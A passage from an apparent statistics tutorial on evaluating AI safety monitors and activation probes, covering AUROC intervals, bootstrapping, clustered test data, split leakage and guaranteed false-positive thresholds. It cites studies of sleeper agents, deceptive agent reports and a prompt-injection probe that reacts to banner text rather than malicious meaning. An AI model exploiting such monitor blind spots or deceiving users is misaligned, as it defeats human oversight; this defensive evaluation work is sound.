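With 20 positives and 200 negatives, AUROC is an average over 4,000 pairs. The pairs are far from independent, because a single positive with a very low score can cause up to 200 of them to be misranked. Using n = 4,000 in the formula for a rate's uncertainty would therefore make the AUROC look much more certain than it is.

Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 that accounts for the overlap. For an AUROC of A, with m positives and n negatives,

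variance = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A), Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

At A = 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818, Q₂ is 0.853 and A² is 0.81. With 20 positives and 200 negatives, the three terms in the brackets are 0.09, 0.16 and 8.48. Dividing their sum, 8.73, by 4,000 gives a variance of 0.00218, so the standard error is 0.047.

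| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0.047 | 0.81–0.99 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.046 | 0.81–0.99 |
| 27 | 27 | 0.044 | 0.81–0.99 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.016 | 0.87–0.93 |

Adding 1,800 negatives to the first test set barely changes the standard error, whereas adding 180 positives cuts it to a third. The test set in the third row is the same size as Bajwa and Poesio's small deception set. Its 54 examples give a slightly more precise AUROC than the set with 2,020.

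The AUROC is the average, across positives, of the share of negatives that each positive outscores. Adding negatives makes each share more exact, but a test set with 20 positives still has only 20 shares to average. At an AUROC of 0.90, the shares have a standard deviation of about 0.21 under Hanley and McNeil's formula, so the standard error can't fall below 0.21/√20, or about 0.046, however many negatives the developer collects. If negatives are the rarer class, their number limits the precision in the same way.

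The simple expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ assume that the scores follow exponential distributions, which makes the formula treat positives and negatives differently. It gives a standard error of 0.047 for 20 positives and 200 negatives, but 0.025 if the class sizes are swapped, although AUROC itself is symmetric in the two classes. The formula is therefore most useful for planning, when the developer has no scores yet.

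Once scores exist, DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson's method from 1988 estimates the spread from the data. It makes two lists: for each positive, the share of negatives it outscores, and for each negative, the share of positives that outscore it. The variance of the AUROC is then

variance of the first list / m + variance of the second list / n.

In the example from the first section, the positives scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the negatives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Counting ties as half, the three positives outscore 1, 1 and 0.5 of the negatives, as fractions, and the three negatives are outscored by 0.67, 0.83 and 1 of the positives. Both sets of fractions average 0.83, which is the AUROC. Their variances are 0.083 and 0.028, so the AUROC has a variance of 0.083/3 + 0.028/3 = 0.037 and a standard error of 0.19, which makes an estimate from these six examples very imprecise.

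With few positives and a high AUROC, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors can again give an upper end above 1. A common remedy is to compute the interval for the log-odds of the AUROC, ln(A/(1 − A)), and convert the ends back. For 20 positives and 200 negatives, this changes the interval from 0.81–0.99 to 0.76–0.96. The lower end, which is the one that matters for a safety claim, drops by 5 points.

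### The bootstrap and where it fails

The bootstrap works for any metric and needs no formula. The developer draws 1,000 or 10,000 samples from the test set with replacement, each as large as the test set, and computes the score on each one. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those scores are the ends of the 95% interval.

The spread between retrained versions cannot replace this interval. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input) with five seeds each. The detectors read text rather than model activations. One of them, a logistic regression on word counts, was identical for all five seeds, so its standard deviation across seeds was zero. At its most favourable threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, it flagged 24.1% of 872 harmless prompts from public sources, and sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain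 by about 2.8 points in either direction. Shire and Kim added bootstrap intervals with 10,000 resamples because the spread across seeds misses this error.

The bootstrap has three problems when the test set contains few positives. First, a resample may contain no positives, which leaves AUROC undefined. If the test set has k positives and many negatives, this happens with a probability of about e^(−k), which is 5% for three positives, 0.7% for five and 0.005% for ten. Some programs then return no interval, and others drop the resample without a warning.

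Second, a resample can only repeat positives already in the test set. If the test set has no positive that the probe scores badly, no resample will have one either. Five positives can be resampled in only 126 different combinations, and three positives in only 10. Bootstrap intervals are also too narrow on average. If each positive's contribution to the test score were normally distributed, the bootstrap interval would be about 9% narrower than the correct one with 20 positives and 37% narrower with five.

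The third problem is that a perfect score gets an interval of 1.0 to 1.0, because when every positive outscores every negative in the test set, the same is true in every resample. The formulas of Hanley and McNeil and of DeLong also give a standard error of zero here, so switching to either doesn't help.

The reasoning behind the rule of three still gives a cautious lower limit. Suppose all 20 positives score above the highest of 200 negatives, so the measured AUROC is 1.0. With 97.5% confidence, at least 83% of all positives from this source would score above that highest negative, because 0.83²⁰ is about 2.5%. Also with 97.5% confidence, at least 98% of all negatives would score below it. The true AUROC is at least the product of these two shares, so with 95% confidence it is between 0.81 and 1.0.

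The stratified bootstrap solves the first problem. It resamples the positives and negatives separately and keeps the number of each fixed, so both classes are always present. It suits AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence, and any metric on a test set whose class sizes the developer chose. It is the wrong method for precision, F1 or accuracy on a random sample of traffic, because the number of positives there varies by chance. If a sample of 40 messages has 5 positives, an ordinary resample will typically have between 1 and 9, and the stratified bootstrap leaves out this variation.

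Stratifying does not help with the other two problems. Bowyer and colleagues did not include AUROC in their simulations, but their results for proportions and F1 are a reason to distrust any bootstrap interval based on only a few positives.

### Small test sets in published work

In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) trained linear activation probes to predict whether a language model was about to answer a question correctly. These probes are not safety classifiers. Each experiment used 200 questions, with 120 for training, 40 for validation and 40 for testing. For Mistral-7B answering school mathematics questions directly, the probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on its training data and 0.57 on the test data, with a bootstrap interval of 0.37 to 0.79. The probe could therefore be anything from worse than chance to quite useful.

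Even that interval is probably too narrow. The model answered 11% of the 200 questions correctly, so a test set of 40 with the same share would contain four or five positives. Hanley and McNeil's formula then gives an interval of about 0.3 on either side of the score, compared with the 0.2 that Vera reports.

Of the 18 experiments in the same table, 17 have an interval, and 6 of those intervals exclude 0.5. The other experiment has an AUROC of 0.74 but no interval, which Vera explains is because some resamples contained only one class. Mistral-7B had answered only 6.5% of the questions in that experiment correctly, which suggests that the test set had two or three positives. A stratified bootstrap would have produced an interval, but it would have been unreliable with so few positives.

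In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) avoid such cases by reporting an AUROC only if each class has at least ten responses. They apply this rule to scores based on a model's stated confidence and on the probabilities of its words, not to activation probes. They also print the class counts next to each interval, which makes the effect of small classes easy to see. When they used low stated belief to detect deceptive answers to one benchmark, the AUROC for Qwen3-32B had an interval of 0.84 to 0.92, based on 117 deceptive and 129 other responses. For GPT-OSS-20B, with 27 deceptive and 106 other responses, the interval was 0.50 to 0.70.

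Having ten examples per class makes resamples that contain only one class very rare, but the score is still imprecise. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.074 for an AUROC of 0.90 from ten positives and ten negatives, and the log-odds method gives an interval of 0.64 to 0.98. The ten-per-class rule is best understood as a minimum for reporting a score.

In one experiment in the same paper, GPT-OSS-20B was shown pairs of its own answers and had to predict which it would be more likely to give. It chose the deceptive answer in none of 139 cases, so the bootstrap interval has zero width (0.000 to 0.000). By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 2%, or higher if we account for several of the cases sharing a scenario.

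In a separate experiment, Asad and colleagues trained activation probes to recognise deceptive answers while the model was judging them. One probe on Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 0.943, with an interval of 0.934 to 0.954, from 909 deceptive and 716 other responses. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval of almost the same width. With hundreds of examples in both classes, the choice of method for calculating the interval hardly matters.

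In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) used 30 positives and 30 negatives for each model. Their method detects whether a mathematics problem was in a model's training data, and it computes a score from activations without training a classifier, so it is neither a probe in the usual sense nor a safety classifier. For one model, its AUROC was 0.80, with a margin of error of about ±0.11 by Hanley and McNeil's formula.

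Gwak and colleagues also report that the method detects 46% of positives at a false-positive rate of 5%. With 30 negatives, one false alarm gives a rate of 3.3% and two give 6.7%, so no threshold gives exactly 5%. The Wilson interval is 0.6% to 17% for one false alarm in 30 negatives and 30% to 64% for 14 hits in 30 positives. The tests of all three models used the same 30 negatives, so an unusual set would affect all three results.

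### Comparing two probes

Developers often want to know whether one probe is better than another, for example one that reads a different layer. When both probes are scored on the same test examples, an interval for the difference between their scores is more informative than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. An example that is hard for one probe is usually hard for the other, so much of the sampling error cancels out in the difference.

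Miller gives the standard error of a difference between two scores as

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of results. If the standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for this case, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his own formula gives 1/12.) Miller calls the reduction "free" because it requires no additional data.

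Suppose two monitors process the same 100 positives. The first catches 90 and the second 84.

| | Second catches | Second misses |
|---|---|---|
| First catches | 82 | 8 |
| First misses | 2 | 8 |

The difference is 6 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 15.3 if the results are treated as unrelated. The paired calculation narrows the interval to −0.1 to 12.1, which makes the difference look almost statistically significant.

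McNemar's test uses only the ten positives on which the monitors disagree. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, would have a probability of 11%. The exact test gives weaker evidence of a difference than the normal approximation does, because the comparison depends on ten examples rather than 100. It also tends to be conservative, like the Clopper-Pearson interval.

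The smallest result that can reach the usual 5% level is six disagreements that all favour the same monitor, which has a probability of 3.1%. On a test set with 20 positives, the exact test therefore can't detect a difference in true-positive rates smaller than 30 percentage points. False-positive rates need a separate test on the negatives, because a single test on both classes compares accuracy, which depends mostly on the negatives when positives are rare.

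For AUROC, DeLong's method can also compare two probes on the same examples. The developer makes the two lists for each probe, subtracts the second probe's lists from the first's, example by example, and puts the variances of the differences into the same formula. Suppose two probes have AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.93 on 20 positives and 200 negatives, and their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is 0.061 without pairing and 0.028 with it. Even with pairing, the interval for the improvement of 0.03 runs from about −0.03 to 0.09. Raising its lower end to zero would take about 70 positives and 700 negatives.

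The paired bootstrap does the same for any metric. The developer draws a resample, scores both probes on it and records the difference, then repeats this many times and takes percentiles of the differences. Drawing a separate resample for each probe would lose the benefit of pairing. If the metric is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, a threshold set on validation data stays fixed across resamples, but the developer has to recompute one set on the test negatives in every resample, because it depends on which negatives were drawn.

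Even with paired data, all the non-Bayesian intervals that Bowyer and colleagues tried in simulations had too little coverage on small test sets. They recommend a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between the paired results or, as a simpler alternative with somewhat wider intervals, separate Beta posteriors for the two rates. With separate posteriors, the developer can also answer their question directly by drawing many pairs of rates and counting how often the first is higher. For the monitors that caught 90 and 84 of 100 positives, the first rate is higher in about 89% of draws.

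## What changes when test examples are related to one another?

The intervals in the previous section assume independent examples. Suppose a test set has 200 harmful steps, ten from each of 20 agent runs. The steps in a run share a task, a website and most of their context, so a probe that misses one will probably miss others. The test set therefore provides less information about the true-positive rate than 200 steps from 200 runs would. Similarly, ten paraphrases of one request, or ten prompts that differ only in one word of a template, provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

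A group of related examples is called a cluster. If members of one cluster are in both the training set and the test set, the score is wrong, and usually too high. Putting each cluster entirely in one set corrects this. If several members of a cluster are in the test set, the score may be right, but a confidence interval that treats them as independent is usually too narrow. Resampling whole clusters instead of single examples corrects the interval.

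### The design effect

Suppose every cluster has m examples, and the monitor's results on any two examples from the same cluster have a correlation of r. At r = 1 the monitor catches either all of a cluster or none of it, and at r = 0 the examples might as well be unrelated. The variance of a rate measured on n examples is then

variance = (v / n) × [1 + (m − 1)r],

where v is the variance of a single result. The factor in brackets is the design effect. The 1 is for each result's own variation, and (m − 1)r is for the m − 1 other results in its cluster that tend to vary with it. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would be equally informative.

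If a test set contains 20 runs with 10 harmful steps each, and results within a run have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The effective sample size is then 200/5.5, or about 36. For a monitor that catches 180 of the 200 steps, the standard error of recall rises from 2.1 to 5.0 percentage points, and the Wilson interval widens from 85–93% to 76–96%.

The developer needs more runs, because collecting more steps from the same runs would hardly help. With 100 harmful steps per run, the test set would have 2,000 positives but an effective sample size of just under 40, and adding more steps could not raise it above 20/0.5 = 40.

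Here, m is the number of examples per cluster that are used to compute the metric. In a run with 3 harmful steps and 47 harmless ones, m is 3 for the true-positive rate and 47 for the false-positive rate.

Developers rarely know r in advance, and clusters are rarely the same size. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which needs neither assumption. It amounts to adding up, within each cluster, how far the results lie from the overall average, squaring these sums, adding the squares, taking the square root and dividing by n. Say a monitor is tested on four runs with five harmful steps each, and catches all five steps in three runs but only one in the fourth. Its rate is 80%, or four steps per run, so the sums are 1, 1, 1 and −3. The clustered standard error is √12/20 = 0.173, compared with 0.089 from the formula for independent examples. (Four clusters are too few for a reliable estimate,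 but the arithmetic is the same for 400.)

Miller computed standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three question-answering tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. For MGSM this implies a correlation of about 0.28, so its 2,500 questions are worth about 700 independent ones. These figures don't carry over to probes, but they show how much the correction varies between datasets.

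### Related examples on both sides of the split

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested methods for detecting a language model's wrong answers on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. A small neural network trained on Llama's activations had an AUROC of 0.904 when they split the data by question, and 0.765 when they kept all questions about each scientist in the same set. The network may have learned patterns specific to individual scientists, which help only if the same scientists are also in the test set. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 0.765 comes from cross-validation and the 0.904 from single test sets. The paper's text also gives 0.730 where its table has 0.765.

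Leakage of this kind can also push a score below chance. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an earlier version's results for probes that predict which of two replies a person preferred. One probe labelled each reply separately and was right 21.75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirin had split the data by reply, so 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set, with the same conversation but the opposite label. The probe learned features of the conversation and tended to give the test reply its partner's label. When Kirin split the data by pair instead, the probe's accuracy was 54.9%.

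The other probe classified the difference between the two replies' activations, and the dataset contained each difference twice, once with its sign reversed. If a linear probe without a constant term classifies one of these rows correctly, it always classifies the other correctly too. The difference probe scored 84.5% with the split by row and 61.5% in the corrected version.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes the same fault in pairs of near-identical texts with opposite labels. At one layer, accuracy was 24.4% with a random split and 56% when both texts of a pair were kept on the same side of the split. Accuracy far below chance is therefore a reason to check the split, and results from a leaky split are no basis for choosing a layer.

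Having related examples in both the training and test data does not always change the score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to find errors in a model's reasoning, compared ordinary cross-validation with a version that kept all variants of a problem in one fold. For all five models, the two AUROCs differed by at most 0.003.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of activation probes and guard models, 68% of the test cases shared a source rule with the training data. The AUROC was 0.956 on all test cases and 0.962 on those whose rule did not occur in training. In one domain, removing the cases with shared rules lowered the AUROC from 0.909 to 0.731, but only 31 cases were left, which gives a margin of error of about 0.18 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. Eight other domains had 30 or fewer cases left and an AUROC of exactly 1.0, so they add little evidence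 that the overlap is harmless.

Since nobody can tell beforehand whether overlap matters, it is safest to split by group from the start:

1. Identify the unit that produced the related examples, such as the agent run, the original prompt, the template or the source document. If several runs share a task, use the task.
2. Label every example with the identifier of its unit.
3. Assign whole units at random to the training, validation and test sets. For cross-validation, the scikit-learn function StratifiedGroupKFold does this while keeping the share of positives in each fold as even as it can.
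4. Count the units that appear in more than one set. As Kirin points out, the count must be zero.

### The cluster bootstrap

A split by group still leaves related examples together in the test set. The cluster bootstrap accounts for this by resampling whole clusters instead of single examples:

1. List the k clusters in the test set.
2. Draw k of them at random with replacement.
3. Take every example from each cluster drawn, positives and negatives alike. A cluster drawn twice goes in twice.
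4. Compute the score on the resulting sample.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take percentiles of the scores, as in the ordinary bootstrap.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) resamples whole agent runs to compute intervals for methods that score individual steps. One of these methods, a language model acting as judge, had an AUROC of 0.707, with an interval of 0.652 to 0.762.

The interval describes one trained probe. To include the uncertainty from training, the developer has to retrain the probe in every repetition. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026), a tutorial on medical statistics, recommends refitting all models in this way and giving repeated draws of the same person new identifiers so that they count as separate clusters. If a probe developer resamples the whole dataset before splitting it, these new identifiers can let copies of the same run end up in both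 the training and test sets. It is safer to split first and then resample the training and test clusters separately.

Sometimes only the overall rate is kept, not the judgement on each example. This was the case for the 670 model answers to 52 prompts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which computes a Wilson interval as if there were 52 examples. This amounts to assuming a correlation of 1 between answers to the same prompt, and makes the interval roughly 3.6 times as wide as one based on 670 examples.

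The cluster bootstrap needs enough clusters that contain positives, for the same reasons that the ordinary bootstrap needs enough positives. It doesn't always give a wider interval than the ordinary bootstrap. In Bajwa and Poesio's small deception set, the two versions of a scenario belong to opposite classes, so the examples within each class are unrelated. If some scenarios raise the probe's score for both versions, the AUROC varies less between samples than it would with 54 unrelated texts.

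### A probe with an AUROC of 0.998

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, used resampling by run to test a probe for prompt injection. The agent was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, and the data were 80 recorded runs (trajectories) from Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks. At each step, the model received the recorded screenshot and the correct earlier actions. In one step of each run, they added a banner to the screenshot with a malicious instruction, such as to delete the selected items. In other versions, they put the instruction in the page's underlying text or in a tool's output. A positive label means that an injection is present, whether or not it would have changed the agent's behaviour.

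Activations were recorded at six points in the model and pooled in five ways. Each of the 30 combinations gives 3,584 numbers, so every step had 107,520 features. Training used 48 whole runs, validation used 12 and testing used 20. The test set for each type of injection contained 20 injected steps and about 200 clean ones.

A logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.998 for banners (interval 0.991 to 1.000), 0.705 for page text (0.600 to 0.818) and 0.771 for tool output (0.630 to 0.902). The intervals come from 1,000 resamples of whole runs.

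Each run had one injected step, so the 20 positives come from 20 different runs, and only the clean steps are clustered within their class. Hanley and McNeil's formula, which ignores clusters, gives intervals of 0.57 to 0.84 and 0.65 to 0.90 for the two text versions, similar to those from resampling by run. Resampling by run was the right choice but made little difference here. It would matter much more if each run had ten injected steps.

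After seeing the 0.998 result, Li and colleagues asked whether the probe was detecting malicious instructions or just banners. For each test run, they made three control banners on the same screenshot, with the same position, size and colour as the malicious one. One had scrambled characters, one had a harmless instruction of about the same length, and one had no text. They then scored the steps with these control banners using the banner probe, without retraining it.

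| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of malicious banner against this one | Runs in which the malicious banner scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 (0.327–0.647) | 11 of 20 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 (0.585–0.867) | 18 of 20 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 (0.970–1.000) | 20 of 20 |

The probe separated gibberish banners from clean steps as well as it separated malicious banners from clean steps. It scored empty banners much lower, so it was responding mostly to the banner text, whatever the text meant, rather than just to the coloured rectangle. The gibberish banners kept the characters, punctuation and capital letters of the attacks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of dense text from that of an attack-like style.

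The interval for the scrambled banners, 0.327 to 0.647, includes chance performance (0.5), but it also includes 0.40 and 0.60, and a true AUROC of 0.60 would mean a weak but real ability to recognise malicious text. The result therefore does not prove that the probe performs at chance. With 20 examples of each kind, the test could only have detected a large difference from chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as a warning sign.

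To show that performance is close to chance, the developer has to decide in advance what counts as close, such as an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55, and then obtain a confidence interval entirely within that range. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, this would take about 260 independent examples of each class, even if the measured AUROC were exactly 0.5.

The 0.718 for harmless instructions suggests that the probe is at least partly sensitive to content. But there were only five harmless texts, matched to five malicious ones, so the 20 test runs used the same few texts repeatedly. Runs that share a text also form a cluster, and resampling by run ignores this. For judging whether the result would hold with new wordings, the sample size is closer to five than to 20.

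### What the interval leaves out

Li and colleagues state that their intervals cover only the variation between test runs. They held fixed the trained probe, the split into training and test runs, the set of attack texts, and the choice of controls, which they made after seeing the first result. A developer can measure some of the remaining variation by retraining the probe on resamples of the training runs. Their linear probe trains in less than ten seconds, so 1,000 resamples would take under three hours.

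Resampling could not have revealed the banner problem because in every resample, as in the full dataset, all of the positives had a banner and none of the negatives did. A test set of 2,000 runs built the same way would only have narrowed the interval around 0.998. That interval fairly describes how well the probe separates these injected steps from these clean ones, but a developer wants to know whether the probe detects malicious instructions. On real websites, where harmless banners are common, it could raise many false alarms. In the control experiment, half of the harmless instructions received probe scores of 0.998 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

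Some familiar checks also fail to detect this problem. When Li and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled labels, its test AUROC was 0.492. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the 0.998, but shuffling also breaks the link between banners and labels, so it can't show whether the probe relies on banners. In an earlier control, the probe had an AUROC of only 0.537 when separating harmless banners from clean steps, which misleadingly suggested that it was specific to attacks. Those banners differed from the malicious ones in colour, length and style, and once these were matched, the AUROC rose to 0.993.

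The text versions had a different cue, prompt length. A classifier that used four numbers, including the difference in prompt length between a step and its clean version, reached an AUROC of 1.000 for both page text and tool output. The design guaranteed this, because the difference is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one. This result doesn't show that the probe used length, since the probe never saw the clean version and scored far lower. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison with harmless inserted text of roughly similar length. The probe scored malicious text above harmless text less often than chance would predict, with AUROCs of 0.355 (0.232 to 0.493) for page text and 0.362 (0.211 to 0.520) for tool output.

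Combining data sources can also create a cue. In Mendi and Bent's experiments, the moments when the model should speak came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of the moments when it should stay silent came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe could do well by telling the two sources apart. When they tested within one type of scenario at a time, probes on activations from before the model's reasoning had an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt.

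Finding such cues requires new data in which the suspected cue is no longer correlated with the label. For their own study, Li and colleagues suggest putting banners on both harmless and attacked pages from the start, and training the probe to tell malicious content from harmless content.

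## How can a low false-positive rate be shown?

Almost all the messages a safety monitor processes are harmless, so the number of alarms reviewers can check limits how high its false-positive rate can be. If the monitor processes 100,000 harmless messages a day and reviewers can check 500 alarms, the rate has to be 0.5% or lower. Every threshold the developer can use then lies in the leftmost 0.5% of the ROC graph.

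AUROC barely reflects performance at very low false-positive rates. The area under the curve between false-positive rates of 0 and 1% is at most 0.01, so catching every positive in that range instead of none adds at most 0.01 to AUROC. In the AUROC formula from McDermott and colleagues, a false positive has the same weight whether it ranks at the top or far down.

It is possible to work out how much a high AUROC guarantees. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of A and catches a share t of the positives at a false-positive rate of α. The ROC curve never falls, so its height is at most t to the left of α and at most 1 to the right. The area under it is therefore at most αt + (1 − α), which gives

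t ≥ 1 − (1 − A) / α.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 must catch at least 80% of positives at a false-positive rate of 5%, but it may catch none at a rate of 1%.

### True-positive rates at fixed false-positive rates

One proposal for classifiers that detect misaligned behaviour is to report the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to draw the ROC curve with logarithmic axes. False-positive rates below 1% take up half the width of a logarithmic axis that runs from 0.01% to 100%, compared with a hundredth of a linear axis.

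The idea of reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate comes from research on privacy attacks, which try to extract secrets about individuals from data. An attack that succeeds with certainty for one person in 1,000 and guesses for everyone else is a serious threat, but its AUROC is 0.5005, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, its true-positive rate is about 100 times that of guessing.

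An early example from AI safety concerns sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic built linear probes from generic pairs of sentences, in which a model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The probes had AUROCs above 0.99. Follow-up figures for the post's main plot put the true-positive rate at 96.8% for a false-positive rate of 5%, 89.5% for 1% and 25.6% for 0.1%. In 100,000 messages with 100 positives, those rates would mean:

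| False-positive rate | Positives caught | Positives missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97 | 3 | 4,995 |
| 1% | 89 | 11 | 999 |
| 0.1% | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The same monitor, with the same AUROC, can be good for a developer who can tolerate 1,000 false alarms and poor for one who can tolerate only 100. These models were also easy to monitor in one respect, because Anthropic had trained the harmful behaviour into them and found that their activations represented it very prominently.

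*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on agents that carried out everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox. A language model checked each agent's report to the user against a record of the agent's actions, and labelled reports that misled the user. Zhang and colleagues then replayed the agents' runs through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. Each run's score was the highest probe score for any token in the agent's text.

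On runs by Gemini agents, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, with 37 positives and 295 negatives. A detector that combined this probe with two others, for concealment and for evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943. It raised an alarm if any of the three probes crossed its threshold.

| False-positive rate | False-claim probe | Wilson interval | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
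| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 9–34% | 17.9% (7 of 39) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 41–71% | 35.9% (14 of 39) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 91–100% | 74.4% (29 of 39) |

Allowing 2% false positives instead of 1% tripled the number of false claims the probe caught. The combined detector had only two more positives to find than the false-claim probe, but at a 5% false-positive rate it missed at least eight runs that the false-claim probe caught on its own. This is probably because the three combined probes share one allowance of false positives, so each needs a higher threshold.

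Probes with the same AUROC can differ greatly at 1%. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained a probe for harmful prompts on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Its AUROC was also 0.979, but it caught 74% of positives at a false-positive rate of 1%. (The comparison is rough, because the 1% refers to prompts for this probe and to single turns of a run for the one in *AgentDecept*.)

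Shire and Kim also cite a better result from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). The probe in that paper had an AUROC above 0.998 against control responses, and at a 1% false-positive rate on those responses it caught 96% of the deceptive answers in one dataset. The same threshold might not give a 1% false-positive rate on honest answers to questions that invite deception.

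### How exact is a threshold?

To get a false-positive rate of 1%, a developer usually scores a set of harmless examples and chooses a threshold that 1% of them reach. With 1,000 examples, as in part of Shire and Kim's study, the threshold is about the tenth-highest score. It therefore depends on a handful of unusual examples, and a different sample would have given a different threshold.

If the threshold is the r-th highest score among m independent harmless examples, the share of all harmless examples that score above it has a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, whatever the distribution of the scores. The table gives the middle 95% of this Beta distribution for a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless examples.

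| Harmless examples | Threshold | True false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | highest score | 0.03–3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.5–1.7% |
| 5,000 | 50th-highest score | 0.7–1.3% |

The true false-positive rate is above 1% in 37% of samples of 100 examples and in 46% of samples of 1,000, though with 1,000 it is rarely far above. A probe like the one in *AgentDecept* catches a fifth of the positives at a true rate of 1% and more than half at 2%.

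Shire and Kim split their negatives at random into one part that sets the threshold and another that tests it, repeated the split 1,000 times and averaged the results. Averaging keeps the result from depending on a single random split, but every split uses the same pool of negatives.

### The minimum number of negatives

A developer may want to be confident that the true false-positive rate stays below a limit, not only that the threshold is right on average. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates how many negative examples this takes.

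Take m independent negatives and flag only scores above the highest of them. Let c be the score that a share α of all negatives exceed, where α is the limit. The threshold is too low only if all m negatives in the sample scored below c. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the probability that all of them do is (1 − α)^m. To keep this risk at or below δ, the developer needs

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

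For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Negatives needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This is the rule of three in reverse, since the number of negatives needed is always about 3/α. With fewer negatives, no finite threshold has the guarantee unless the developer assumes a shape for the score distribution, such as a normal distribution. Such an assumption is hard to check because the shape matters most at the extreme end, where there are hardly any scores.

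A developer with only the minimum number of negatives has to set a very strict threshold to get the guarantee. Setting it at the highest of 59 scores keeps the false-positive rate below 5% with 95% confidence, but the true rate at this threshold averages only 1 in 60, or 1.7%. The monitor will therefore miss positives that it could have caught within the 5% limit. With more negatives, the developer can set the threshold at a lower-ranked score. For a limit of 1% and 1,000 negatives, the fifth-highest score is strict enough for 95% confidence, but the usual choice of the tenth-highest is not.

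The formula contains no positives, so it doesn't measure detection. A monitor that never raises an alarm meets any limit on false positives. A probe that gives harmful and harmless messages the same distribution of scores can also have a false-positive rate guaranteed to be at most 1%, but it will then catch at most 1% of harmful messages. How many positives a monitor catches at its threshold is a separate measurement with its own sample size.

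The guarantee also holds only if the negatives are independent and come from the same source as the traffic the monitor will run on. For example, 299 steps from 30 agent runs are not enough for a limit of 1%, because steps from the same run are not independent.

### Four tests of guaranteed thresholds

Gao applied this method to four prediction tasks. In each, he fitted the probe on one part of the data, set thresholds on separate negatives for false-positive limits of 5% and 10%, and measured both rates on test data.

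- Models Under Pressure is the collection of high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues' work. The probe had to recognise a high-stakes input.
- In the LASR data, the probe had to predict from a request whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse it.
- AgentDojo tests agents on prompt injection. The probe read the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent just after a tool had returned a malicious instruction, and had to predict whether the agent would carry it out.
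- ST-WebAgentBench has agents operate business software in a browser. The probe had to predict whether the agent would fail at its task.

The table gives the results for probes that used only activations. Each pair of percentages is the false-positive rate on test data followed by the true-positive rate.

| Data | Negatives for the threshold | AUROC | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
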